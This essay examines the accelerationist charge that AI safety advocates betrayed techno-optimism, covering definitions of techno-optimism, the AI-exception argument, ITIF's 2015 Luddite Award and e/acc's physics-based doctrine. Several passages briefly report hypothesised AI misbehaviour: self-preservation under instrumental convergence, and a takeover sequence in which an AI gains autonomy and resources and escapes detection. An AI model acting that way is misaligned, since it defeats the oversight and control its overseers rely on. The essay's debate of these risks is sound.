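# The accelerationist charge that AI safety advocates betrayed techno-optimism

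## What are AI safety advocates accused of betraying?

Techno-optimism is the view that technology makes, or at least can make, the good prevail over the bad. Since 2015, and more loudly since 2022, some of its defenders have accused AI safety advocates of turning against this view. AI safety advocates hold that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and they urge research or rules to prevent one. The accusers include investors, think-tank analysts and followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for the fastest possible development of AI. Their insults include "decel", short for decelerationist, for anyone who wants to slow AI or economic growth; "doomer", for anyone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction; and "Luddite", for any opponent of technology, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

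Yet many of these supposed enemies of technology build it for a living or favour nearly all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. On *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the augmentation of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even defend the coal smoke of industrial London, despite the lung cancer it caused, because industrialisation left the world better off.

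The campaign group PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, says in its *FAQ* that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, though it gives no count. The scientist Michael Nielsen felt the conflict personally. He spent much of 2011 to 2015 working on AI and wrote a book about neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that he later thought of taking the book offline and becoming an anti-AI activist, and calls the conflict "sometimes gut-wrenching".

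### What a techno-optimist has to believe

Whether such people have betrayed techno-optimism depends on what techno-optimism is, a question philosophers were late to take up. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* (2022) defines it as the stance that good outweighs bad in the world, or will, in large part because of technology. A stance here is a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person maintains over time. Danaher distinguishes several strengths of techno-optimism, roughly as follows.

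| Form | How far the good prevails | How sure the optimist is | What technology contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain | It is necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | It is important |
| Weak | By a small margin | It is possible | It is important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

A person can mix these, for instance by thinking a very good future is possible but far from certain. Danaher also allows for a conservative optimist, who thinks the good prevails today but is at serious risk of being lost, and concludes that people must work to keep it.

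The distinction between two kinds of optimism is more important to the dispute over AI. Some optimists believe that technology *will* turn out well because it follows a beneficial course that humans do not control, while others believe that people *can make* it turn out well. Danaher thinks the first, deterministic kind is indefensible as a view of the future because nobody can reliably forecast technology. Past progress was uneven, and some breakthroughs were luck. He instead defends a modest, "agency-based" optimism. He argues that it is at least possible for technology to help the good prevail, and that whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on collective human effort, including choosing goals and building institutions. He also argues that believing this makes success more likely, because people who believe it act, and that people should therefore cultivate the belief and act on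 it.

The third part is the least well supported. Danaher defends it with psychological studies in which people who were hopeful about their own abilities did better, including patients with HIV and breast cancer. Studies of individuals are weak evidence about how a civilisation behaves. But the other parts do not depend on these studies, and they still give the agency-based optimist a reason to care which technologies people build and under what rules.

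Peter Königs (2022), in *What is Techno-Optimism?*, thought Danaher's test was the wrong one. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has no opinion about the total balance of good and bad. Königs argued that the practical question is whether to welcome a technology. He therefore proposed looking at its "impact/probability distribution", meaning the possible outcomes, how good or bad each would be, and how likely each is. An optimist about a technology thinks this distribution is favourable, meaning that she would rather have the technology arrive than keep things as they are.

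Königs gives an example that fits this dispute. If someone believes a technology has about an 80% chance of doing good on balance and about a 20% chance of ending the human species, he classes her as a pessimist about that technology, even though she expects it to go well. To him, saying "we can be optimistic about AI" when it has only a 20% chance of destroying civilisation would sound like a cynical joke.

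An AI researcher who holds those odds about advanced AI and likes every other technology can be a moderate techno-optimist on Danaher's scale. She thinks a good outcome more likely than not, and Danaher reserves the term for attitudes to technology as a whole rather than to single inventions. On Königs's definition she is a pessimist about AI, and Königs applies the same test to technology as a whole. If she expects companies to build the dangerous systems whatever anyone does, the 20% chance of extinction belongs in her estimate of technology in general, which makes her a techno-pessimist. She avoids this only if she thinks people can stop, slow or repair those systems, so her optimism depends on a belief in human agency.

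Strong techno-optimism holds that the good is certain to prevail. Nobody who gives extinction a serious chance believes that, so the charge of betrayal is correct by this standard. That leaves open why anyone should have been loyal to the strong form. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* (Slow Boring, 2023), accused its defenders of wrongly inferring that each new technology must be a benefit because technology on the whole has been an enormous one. His counterexample was fentanyl. Chemists have become much more productive at making and distributing it, which few people in San Francisco welcome.

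A reader of the essay replied that the optimists distrust activists and officials to decide which progress to allow, rather than believing that all progress is good. That view is more defensible, but it shifts the argument from technology to who should govern it, and someone can doubt regulators while also fearing superintelligence.

### The AI exception

The position that most of the accused hold is the AI exception: speed up most technology, but treat the most advanced AI with special caution. It rests on two terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Advocates of the exception think that AI poses an existential risk largely because nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than its makers. As an argument,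 it runs like this:

1. Most technologies do more good than harm, and people recover from the ones that go wrong.
2. Society should therefore develop most technology quickly.
3. The most advanced AI, if companies build it with present methods, carries a real chance of extinction or a comparable loss.
4. Nobody recovers from extinction, so trial and error cannot put the mistake right.
5. Society should not stake everything on one gamble, even at good odds.
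6. So society should develop most technology quickly and treat the most advanced AI with special caution.

Advocates give several reasons for singling out AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may gamble with their own lives, but object that superintelligence would put everyone's at risk. *Pausing AI is progress*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that earlier tools had no goals of their own. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would also shorten the time until a small group can cause a catastrophe.

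The fifth step resembles a mathematical argument about betting. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a gambler with $1,000 who can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time, at double or nothing. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so a gambler who bets everything on each of five flips ends with about $7,600 on average, but has a 24% chance of holding $32,000 and a 76% chance of holding nothing. The Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the size of a bet, gives the fraction to stake on an even-money bet as 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning, which is half in this case. A gambler who follows the rule never goes broke, and in the long run the money grows by about 14% a flip.

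Alexander wrote that science and technology are great bets of this sort, and that society should take them whenever the stake is less than the whole world. If society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few accidents will kill some people while everyone else prospers. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024.

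The analogy does not prove the fifth step, however. Kelly's rule maximises the rate at which money grows over many bets, so it treats total ruin as infinitely bad. A gambler who cared only about average winnings would keep betting everything. Alexander also concedes that every invention, including the first vaccination, carries some minute chance of ending the world. The argument therefore needs a probability of extinction below which society should go ahead. Königs raises the same question about superintelligence but leaves it open.

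A critic can therefore reject the exception in two ways, by thinking the risk negligible or by thinking it real but not worth acting on. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell complains that confident dismissals of AI risk seldom make clear which of these the critic means. Experts do not generally think the risk negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts knew least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments may create concern, or worried people may just read more about them. Either way, agreeing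 that researchers should be concerned is much weaker than agreeing to slow down.

An older reason for suspicion is that everybody who has opposed a technology thought it was a special case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reminded Alexander of the campaigners against nuclear power, who were sure they were saving the world but left it burning more fossil fuel. Alexander accepts this history. So, broadly, does Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause and thinks technology has done more good than harm. But in *The technology bucket error* (2023) she denies that this record can settle anything about AI. "Technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and chemical weapons, and she thinks the category is too loose to use for forecasting. One of her readers, who thought the existential risk from AI was far too high and supported careful regulation, still defended "technology is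 good" as a rule of thumb. Like "lying is bad", the reader argued, it is usually true and open to correction by strong evidence. On that reading, the record of past technology fairly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants an exception, though they might be able to meet it.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objects that AI may not be separable from the rest of technology. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett argues that if AI can substitute for human labour, it will come to drive most innovation and most improvement in living standards, and a pause now would resemble a pause on electricity in 1880. One reader answered that growth would pass 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would still be building it into robots and other products. Barnett replied that limiting the supply of AI chips would slow that work too. This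 is the strongest objection to treating AI as an exception, since AI would then account for most future progress, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

Much also depends on how wide the exception is. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not imply a halt to all AI research or to systems already on the market. PauseAI wants a ban on more powerful general systems until developers can build them to be provably safe and under democratic control. Both proposals leave most existing AI alone, but PauseAI's has no end date and could last for decades. The accusers have not always distinguished between the two. In ITIF's *AI’s Great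 “Pause” Debate* (2023), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-funded think tank, said of the six-month proposal, "The sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon."

### The charges

The charge of Luddism is that AI safety advocates fear new machines as people always have, and will look just as foolish in hindsight. The charge of delay is that by slowing AI they hold back medicines and prosperity, and let people die whom faster progress would have saved. The charge of cultism is that they follow prophets of doom, or act as a priesthood that decides what others may build. The charge of regulatory capture is that, knowingly or not, they serve firms that want rules to keep out competitors. Jason Crawford's *Will AI kill us all?* uses the economists' phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for such alliances of the cynical and the sincere. The charge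 of desertion is that people who once looked to technology to free humanity from its limits have lost faith in it.

Only the charges of Luddism and desertion are strictly about betraying techno-optimism. Someone who loves technology could still cause deaths by delaying it, or unintentionally serve a monopolist, so an advocate cannot answer every charge by showing that she loves technology.

The quarrel is fairly recent. ITIF gave its Luddite Award for 2015 to people who warn of an AI apocalypse. The first known e/acc newsletter appeared in May 2022. The pause letter followed in March 2023, and that May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about existential risk. In June the investor Marc Andreessen likened believers in AI risk to a cult, and in October his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed existential risk among its enemies. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the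 cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded in November with his own version of techno-optimism. Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) welcomed it as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are opposed. In January 2026, Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) based the case for speed on the benefits to billions of people now alive. By June, Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reported, the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg was using "Luddite" for the idea that AI will destroy jobs, a worry unrelated to extinction.

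## Why have warnings about AI been called Luddism since 2015?

On 30 June 2015, six months before ITIF called AI "alarmists" Luddites, it held a debate in Washington on whether superintelligent computers were really a threat to humanity. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists five speakers: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit; the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin; and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president.

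None of Atkinson's fellow panelists argued against AI research, the news site InsideSources reported. Atkinson wanted to double or triple it because he expected AI to cure diseases and relieve poverty. He scolded the rest of the panel for suggesting to policymakers and the media that "we could all die". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism. Soares answered that the call to action was not "Stop doing AI". He said that billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, but very little time went into making it conform with human goals. He added that even a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal", though he admitted that the press coverage was often sensational and that almost every article he appeared in had two pictures of the Terminator.

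The panel's guesses about when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. Russell said that AI would threaten humanity only if people made it a threat, and that too few researchers were working to prevent that. Veloso was less worried. She doubted that anyone would soon combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, and said that even a hair dryer carries some risk, but she also wanted funding for research on building protections into AI. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way. His quarrel with Russell and Soares was therefore mostly about whether to discuss extinction in public.

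### The Luddite Award

ITIF (2015) had created its annual Luddite Awards that January to shame those who had done most in 2014 "to smash the engines of innovation". According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015), the first winners were Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had stopped Tesla from opening its own stores. ITIF had thus treated Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as a wronged innovator in the first year, but he was among the nominees in the second.

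ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December:

- "alarmists", including Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse"
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", meaning autonomous weapons
- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence-plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing
- the US paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
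- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
- Wyoming, for effectively outlawing citizen science
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red-light cameras

Nearly all of these had blocked a particular technology or policy, or were trying to. The AI alarmists were there for describing a danger.

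In January 2016, after a month-long online vote open to the public, ITIF announced that they had won with 27%. It didn't say how many people had voted, and an open online poll mostly measures the enthusiasm of those who find it. Some of the press then muddled the result. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, counted everyone who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons among the winners, although ITIF had nominated that campaign separately.

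Atkinson made a large concession about Musk and Hawking when he announced the result: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. He faulted them for giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society by demonising AI.

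### Did alarm cost money?

After that concession, the charge rests on the effects of what Musk and Hawking said. The argument is that talk of extinction frightens the public and policymakers, who then support less research and adopt AI more slowly, which hurts productivity, jobs and wages, and that society gets nothing in return because the danger is so remote. Atkinson thought the campaign could "dry up" all funding for AI except money for controlling it, and asked what legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

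Fear of AI did eventually reach policymakers, but much later than ITIF expected. In July 2016, ITIF's *5 Myths About Future AI* (2016) warned that a "tipping point" was approaching, when policymakers might decide to "ratchet back the pace of progress". The open letter asking for a six-month pause came almost seven years later. It was 2026 before *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, could cite a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Not all of the public's fear comes from talk of extinction. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reported that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year feared that AI would replace jobs their families depend on.

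Investment in AI did not fall. Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that the field had received more money than ever during the previous two years of argument about its dangers. (Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute.) Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) reports that by 2019 venture funds, governments and large companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year, and had spent more in five years than in all the field's earlier history. In February 2026 Atkinson himself was asking whether there was too much enthusiasm. ITIF's *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (2026) summarises his answer, which is that there may be a few hiccups, followed by robust growth.

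Worry about AI was part of the reason for some of the investment in it, so it is hard to argue that the alarm only discouraged investment. In December 2015, the month of the nominations, Musk and others founded OpenAI and committed $1 billion to developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Russell and Tegmark called this arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history, and pointed out that one of ITIF's supposed Luddites had supplied a large share. Atkinson could still say that investment would have grown even faster without the alarm, and total spending cannot rule that out.

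The claim that AI raises productivity has better support, most of it published after the award. Center for Data Innovation's *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy* (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found gains in labour productivity, largest in finance and high-skill services. It also cites Goldman Sachs economists, who estimate that wide adoption could add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade. ITIF's own comparison found that countries where more firms use AI produce more per hour worked, but this may be because firms in productive countries are quicker to buy new software.

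Wages are harder to judge. *The AI ‘job apocalypse’ that never came*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports research by the investment company Vanguard in which jobs and wages grew faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. This is evidence against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since exposed occupations also differ from others in pay and education. If AI does raise wages, the loss from slowing it depends on how many years a warning delays it, which ITIF did not estimate.

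ITIF was most confident that the danger was remote, and that part of its case has held up worst. In a passage quoted by IBTimes UK, it called full autonomy debatable but said it "should not be debatable" that such a future was "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark objected that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers' estimates in surveys ranged from "not very far off" to "never". They added that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so even a distant danger justified starting early. ITIF has since become less certain. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026, Daniel Castro listed things that AI still does badly, such as running a general-purpose household robot, but acknowledged that these limits "do not mean that superintelligence is impossible or distant".

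### Russell's reply

In *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of machines more capable than people, Russell called the award's definition of a Luddite odd. It would include Musk and Bill Gates. It would also include Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who raised concerns about intelligent machines and helped found the sciences behind them. Russell and Tegmark had written in 2015 that if such people were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning".

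Atkinson had already partly answered this reply by conceding that Musk and Hawking were pioneers, and a great inventor can still be wrong about someone else's invention. Russell's comparison with nuclear engineering is more useful. He wrote that calling worried AI researchers Luddites is like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out that a fission reaction needs control. The engineers want the reactor to work and see control as part of that. Russell attributed the accusation to "tribalism in defense of technological progress".

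He also paraphrased Atkinson's message at the debate as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding", and replied that if nobody knew of the risks, nobody would pay for research to reduce them. The paraphrase is a little unfair to Atkinson, who had said he supported funding for safety and objected to "doomsday" language. But legislators will want to know what catastrophe the research is meant to prevent before they fund it.

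Others had accused people who talk about AI risk of ignoring the benefits. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell cites Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars. Russell thought they had it backwards, because there will be no benefits unless the risks are dealt with. He gave the example of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate. A defender of rapid progress might reply that frightened voters did more harm than the accidents, but real accidents caused that fear, and engineers who prevented them would have helped the industry more than any amount of reassurance.

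The nuclear comparison suits people who want to build the reactor safely, but not those who want nobody to build it. Russell noted in 2019 that discussions of AI risk generally avoided proposals to curtail research, and that nobody had yet found a plausible form for such a rule. Soares assured the audience in 2015 that no one was asking them to stop doing AI, but he now wants nobody to build superintelligence. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) quoted ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Soares did not fit that definition when Atkinson made the accusation, but he does now, for one technology. The definition is so broad that it would also cover anyone who had tried to hold back leaded petrol, so a person can fit it and still be right.

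### What the Luddites wanted

The blog post *Luddites Didn't Stop Industrial Machinery; Cognitive Workers Won't Stop AI* (2026) lists the specific complaints of the historical Luddites, who protested between 1811 and 1816. They objected that the new machinery reduced wages, replaced skilled workers with cheaper ones, lowered product quality and shifted the gains from workers to owners.

*Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a February 2016 ACM Ubiquity critique of ITIF's prize, points out that the Luddites did not try to stop all innovation in their industry. They smashed machines that threatened, "quite realistically", to put them out of work. The critique quotes the economist Paul Krugman on an English petition that asked how men "thrown out of employ" were to provide for their families, and what trade they should teach their children. Krugman did not think these questions were foolish. Mechanisation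 eventually raised British living standards, but typical workers may have gained nothing in its early stages, and those who had worked hard to learn a skill often lost the most. Parliament had made machine-breaking a crime in 1721, punishable by transportation to a penal colony, and it added the death penalty in 1812.

People who fear losing control of AI have a different complaint from the Luddites. The machines that the Luddites broke did what the mill owners wanted, and the workers suffered because the owners kept the gains. Similarly, someone who fears losing her job to AI may well believe that it will work as advertised. Russell and Soares fear a machine that does not do what its owner wants, and human extinction would kill the owner too. Better wages or a share of the profits would have addressed much of the Luddites' complaint, but neither would make an uncontrollable AI system safer.

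Today's safety advocates still resemble the Luddites of the 1810s. Both object to particular machines, and both deny that a machine's owner should be the only person to decide how it is used. But ITIF used "Luddite" to mean someone who opposes innovation in general, which describes neither group well. Many safety advocates are keen on other technologies, such as nuclear power.

### The word since 2015

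Accusers still apply the word "Luddite", or the historical comparison behind it, to two separate fears, one of which is the fear of losing control. In lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel imagined the Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Omaar (2023) made the historical argument more soberly on ITIF's behalf in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. Omaar told senators that technological breakthroughs often bring claims that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control, and asked them to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

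The other fear is of losing work, and here the comparison with the Luddites is much closer to history. The blog post that lists the Luddites' complaints appeared on 13 May 2026 and predicts that office workers will have no more success against AI than the weavers had against machinery. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a July paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case from farming. A century and a half ago, most people did back-breaking work on farms. Machines took over most of that labour without causing widespread unemployment, and few people want the old life back. This is decent evidence that economies can absorb a large loss of jobs over several generations. It is little guide to the effects of a faster change, and no guide to the risk of losing control of AI, because farm machines had no goals of their own.

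ITIF's current position is close to what Atkinson said in 2015 outside the prize announcements. Castro wrote his September 2026 article after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the technology's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro replied that there is no empirical basis for any such number. He argued that extinction would require an AI system to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. He accepted that researchers have demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, but said there is little evidence that the whole sequence will happen.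 He wants governments and companies to pay for testing, containment, monitoring and alignment research, but opposes slowing AI down. He also argued that more capable AI would give safety researchers better tools.

The lack of a track record counts against confident low estimates as much as against Hubinger's. Castro's links are also not independent, because a system that became vastly more capable would find it easier to escape detection and gather resources. He compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could check that fear against nature, since cosmic rays had been hitting the planet at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Still, Castro's article does argue about the evidence, and it makes a better case than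 the award.

Some critics of AI caution now distinguish the people who hold these fears from the people who spread them. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he respects the honesty of anyone sincerely worried about extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He objects to an "anti-AI coalition" that he says tests which messages will turn the public against the technology. Many accusers on Twitter were describing the warnings as a paid influence campaign by September 2026, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), and people can make that charge without calling anyone a Luddite.

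Some of the people the word was meant to embarrass have adopted it. *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015) appeared in The Conversation within about a week of the nominations and pointed out that ITIF had nominated Musk on the same day that his company SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it again. In 2023, the journalist Brian Merchant published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, called himself one, and urged his readers to do the same. He has a better claim to the name than Musk or Hawking, because his main concern is what employers do to workers with new machines.

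## What is effective accelerationism, and whom does it call a "decel"?

"Decel" is a much newer insult than "Luddite", which was two centuries old when ITIF used it against people who worried about AI. It comes from effective accelerationism, a movement with its own doctrine. A Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced the movement in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". He wrote the first newsletter that month with three other pseudonymous users: bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle.

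The word "effective" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Parts of that movement prioritize reducing the danger from AI. In a 2026 interview on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Jezos recalled that when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, "every AI lab was a doomer lab", and that he wanted a counterweight.

The second half of the name comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote about capitalism in the 1990s as an autonomous force that remakes society and may leave humans behind. The founders of e/acc credited Land, in a footnote, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they were much more optimistic about where it leads. Some older accelerationists rejected the movement. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, complaining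 that critics had misunderstood it. "Technological optimism is at the core of e/acc," Tan wrote, and added that he was a moderate Democrat. The blog's writer, who had long thought e/acc was accelerationism for centrists, found this very funny. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) welcomes the optimism and compares e/acc to extropy, a "wildly optimistic philosophy" of the 1990s about using technology to empower people.

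Jezos kept his real name secret until 1 December 2023, when *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified him in Forbes as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a chip company, Extropic. By then the investor Marc Andreessen was calling him a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Verdon told the documentary maker John Greer on Hsu's podcast that he had felt watched at Google and wanted people to judge his ideas without first checking his status. He also said that Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, so he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the prevailing one. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to what he believes, and his longer writing and interviews are more reliable.

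### The doctrine of July 2022

On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the fullest statement of the doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. The argument runs as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England called this dissipative adaptation.
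2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. Life copies itself because more copies consume more energy, and intelligence evolved because it helps living things find resources.
3. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which compete for resources much as organisms do. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
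4. A system adapts faster when its parts differ more, so society should protect variance.
5. Governments that try to control everything from the top suppress variance, and they rely on crude models of a system too complex for anyone to predict.
6. People should therefore leave markets free and help this process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity", instead of slowing it down.

Jezos and bayeslord described the last step as following the "will of the universe". They also said they had no particular allegiance to biological life, so the civilisation they want to expand need not be human.

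### What the physics proves

England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know how much heat a living thing must give off when it copies itself. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, imagined a container of broth that holds one bacterium (state I) and, after one round of cell division, two (state II). He proved that

β⟨Q⟩ + Δ*S* ≥ −ln π(II → I)

Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released, β is one divided by the temperature in units of energy, and Δ*S* is the change in the entropy of the container's contents. π(II → I) is the tiny probability that, over the same length of time, the contents go back to a single bacterium and the food the other one grew from. The left-hand side is the total entropy produced. So the less likely a process is to run backwards, the more entropy it must produce.

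The better-known form of the bound, which England published in 2013, concerns a population whose members copy themselves at a rate *g* and fall back into their original ingredients at a rate δ:

Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/δ)

Δ*s* is the total entropy produced when one replicator makes one copy. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the minimum is zero only when the replication rate *g* equals the decay rate δ. Any net growth therefore produces entropy. England calculated that an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction would have to release 16, which is more than it has available. He also calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the physical minimum.

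The 2013 form may not hold for real populations. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended it to a population of any size *n* and found that the entropy produced in making one replicator would have to be at least ln(*g*/δ) + ln *n*. The second term grows without limit as the population grows, but making one replicator produces a fixed amount of entropy. Kolchinsky concluded that no replicator can have both a constant growth rate per head and a constant rate of decay back into its ingredients. Replicators can decay into other waste products instead, but then no universal law connects the two rates. He accepts the general inequality and objects only to what people have inferred from it about growth.

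Even if both forms are correct, they don't imply that fast replicators are more likely to appear than slow ones, and e/acc's argument depends on that claim. They only set a minimum requirement for copying and compare a process with its own reversal.

Dissipative adaptation comes closer. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), Perunov, Marsland and England argued that matter continually driven by an outside energy source while exchanging heat with its surroundings should tend towards organised states that are exceptionally good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) summarises the idea as saying that the most likely and lasting states tend to be those that formed while the matter absorbed an unusual amount of work and then gave it off as heat.

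*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through the formula term by term and finds no mistake in it. The formula compares two possible outcomes, and the odds between them depend on four things:

- how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium
- how easily each could revert to the starting point
- how much work the matter dissipates, on average, on the way there
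- how consistent that amount is from one route to another

All else being equal, the outcome with more dissipation is more likely. The formula gives the logarithm of the odds, so a difference in dissipation changes the odds exponentially, which is presumably why Jezos and bayeslord chose that word.

But everything else is seldom equal. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy, yet nothing lives there. To explain the difference, a scientist has to study each planet's chemistry, which would be necessary even without the formula. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because no known outside source feeds it energy. The LessWrong essay concludes that the theory cannot support a prediction about the fate of the universe.

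Jezos and bayeslord also went beyond England's work in their claims about life. They treated evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, which they thought explained why living things replicate. Perunov, Marsland and England stressed that their argument made no reference to self-replication or natural selection, and wrote that how a system "learns" to absorb energy without either "remains quite a mystery".

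The argument depends even more on a change of wording. Early in the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe favours futures that convert free energy into entropy. By the time they reach the "will of the universe", it favours civilisations that convert free energy into *utility*. England's physics concerns only entropy, which is very different from utility. A forest fire, which nobody would call progress, turns free energy into entropy much faster than a forest does.

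Verdon has since changed his emphasis. He told Hsu that systems try to predict their surroundings in order to persist, and that they do this by capturing free energy. He takes the idea about prediction from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and is working with people from Friston's school on papers for peer review. He measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

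### Variance, markets and control

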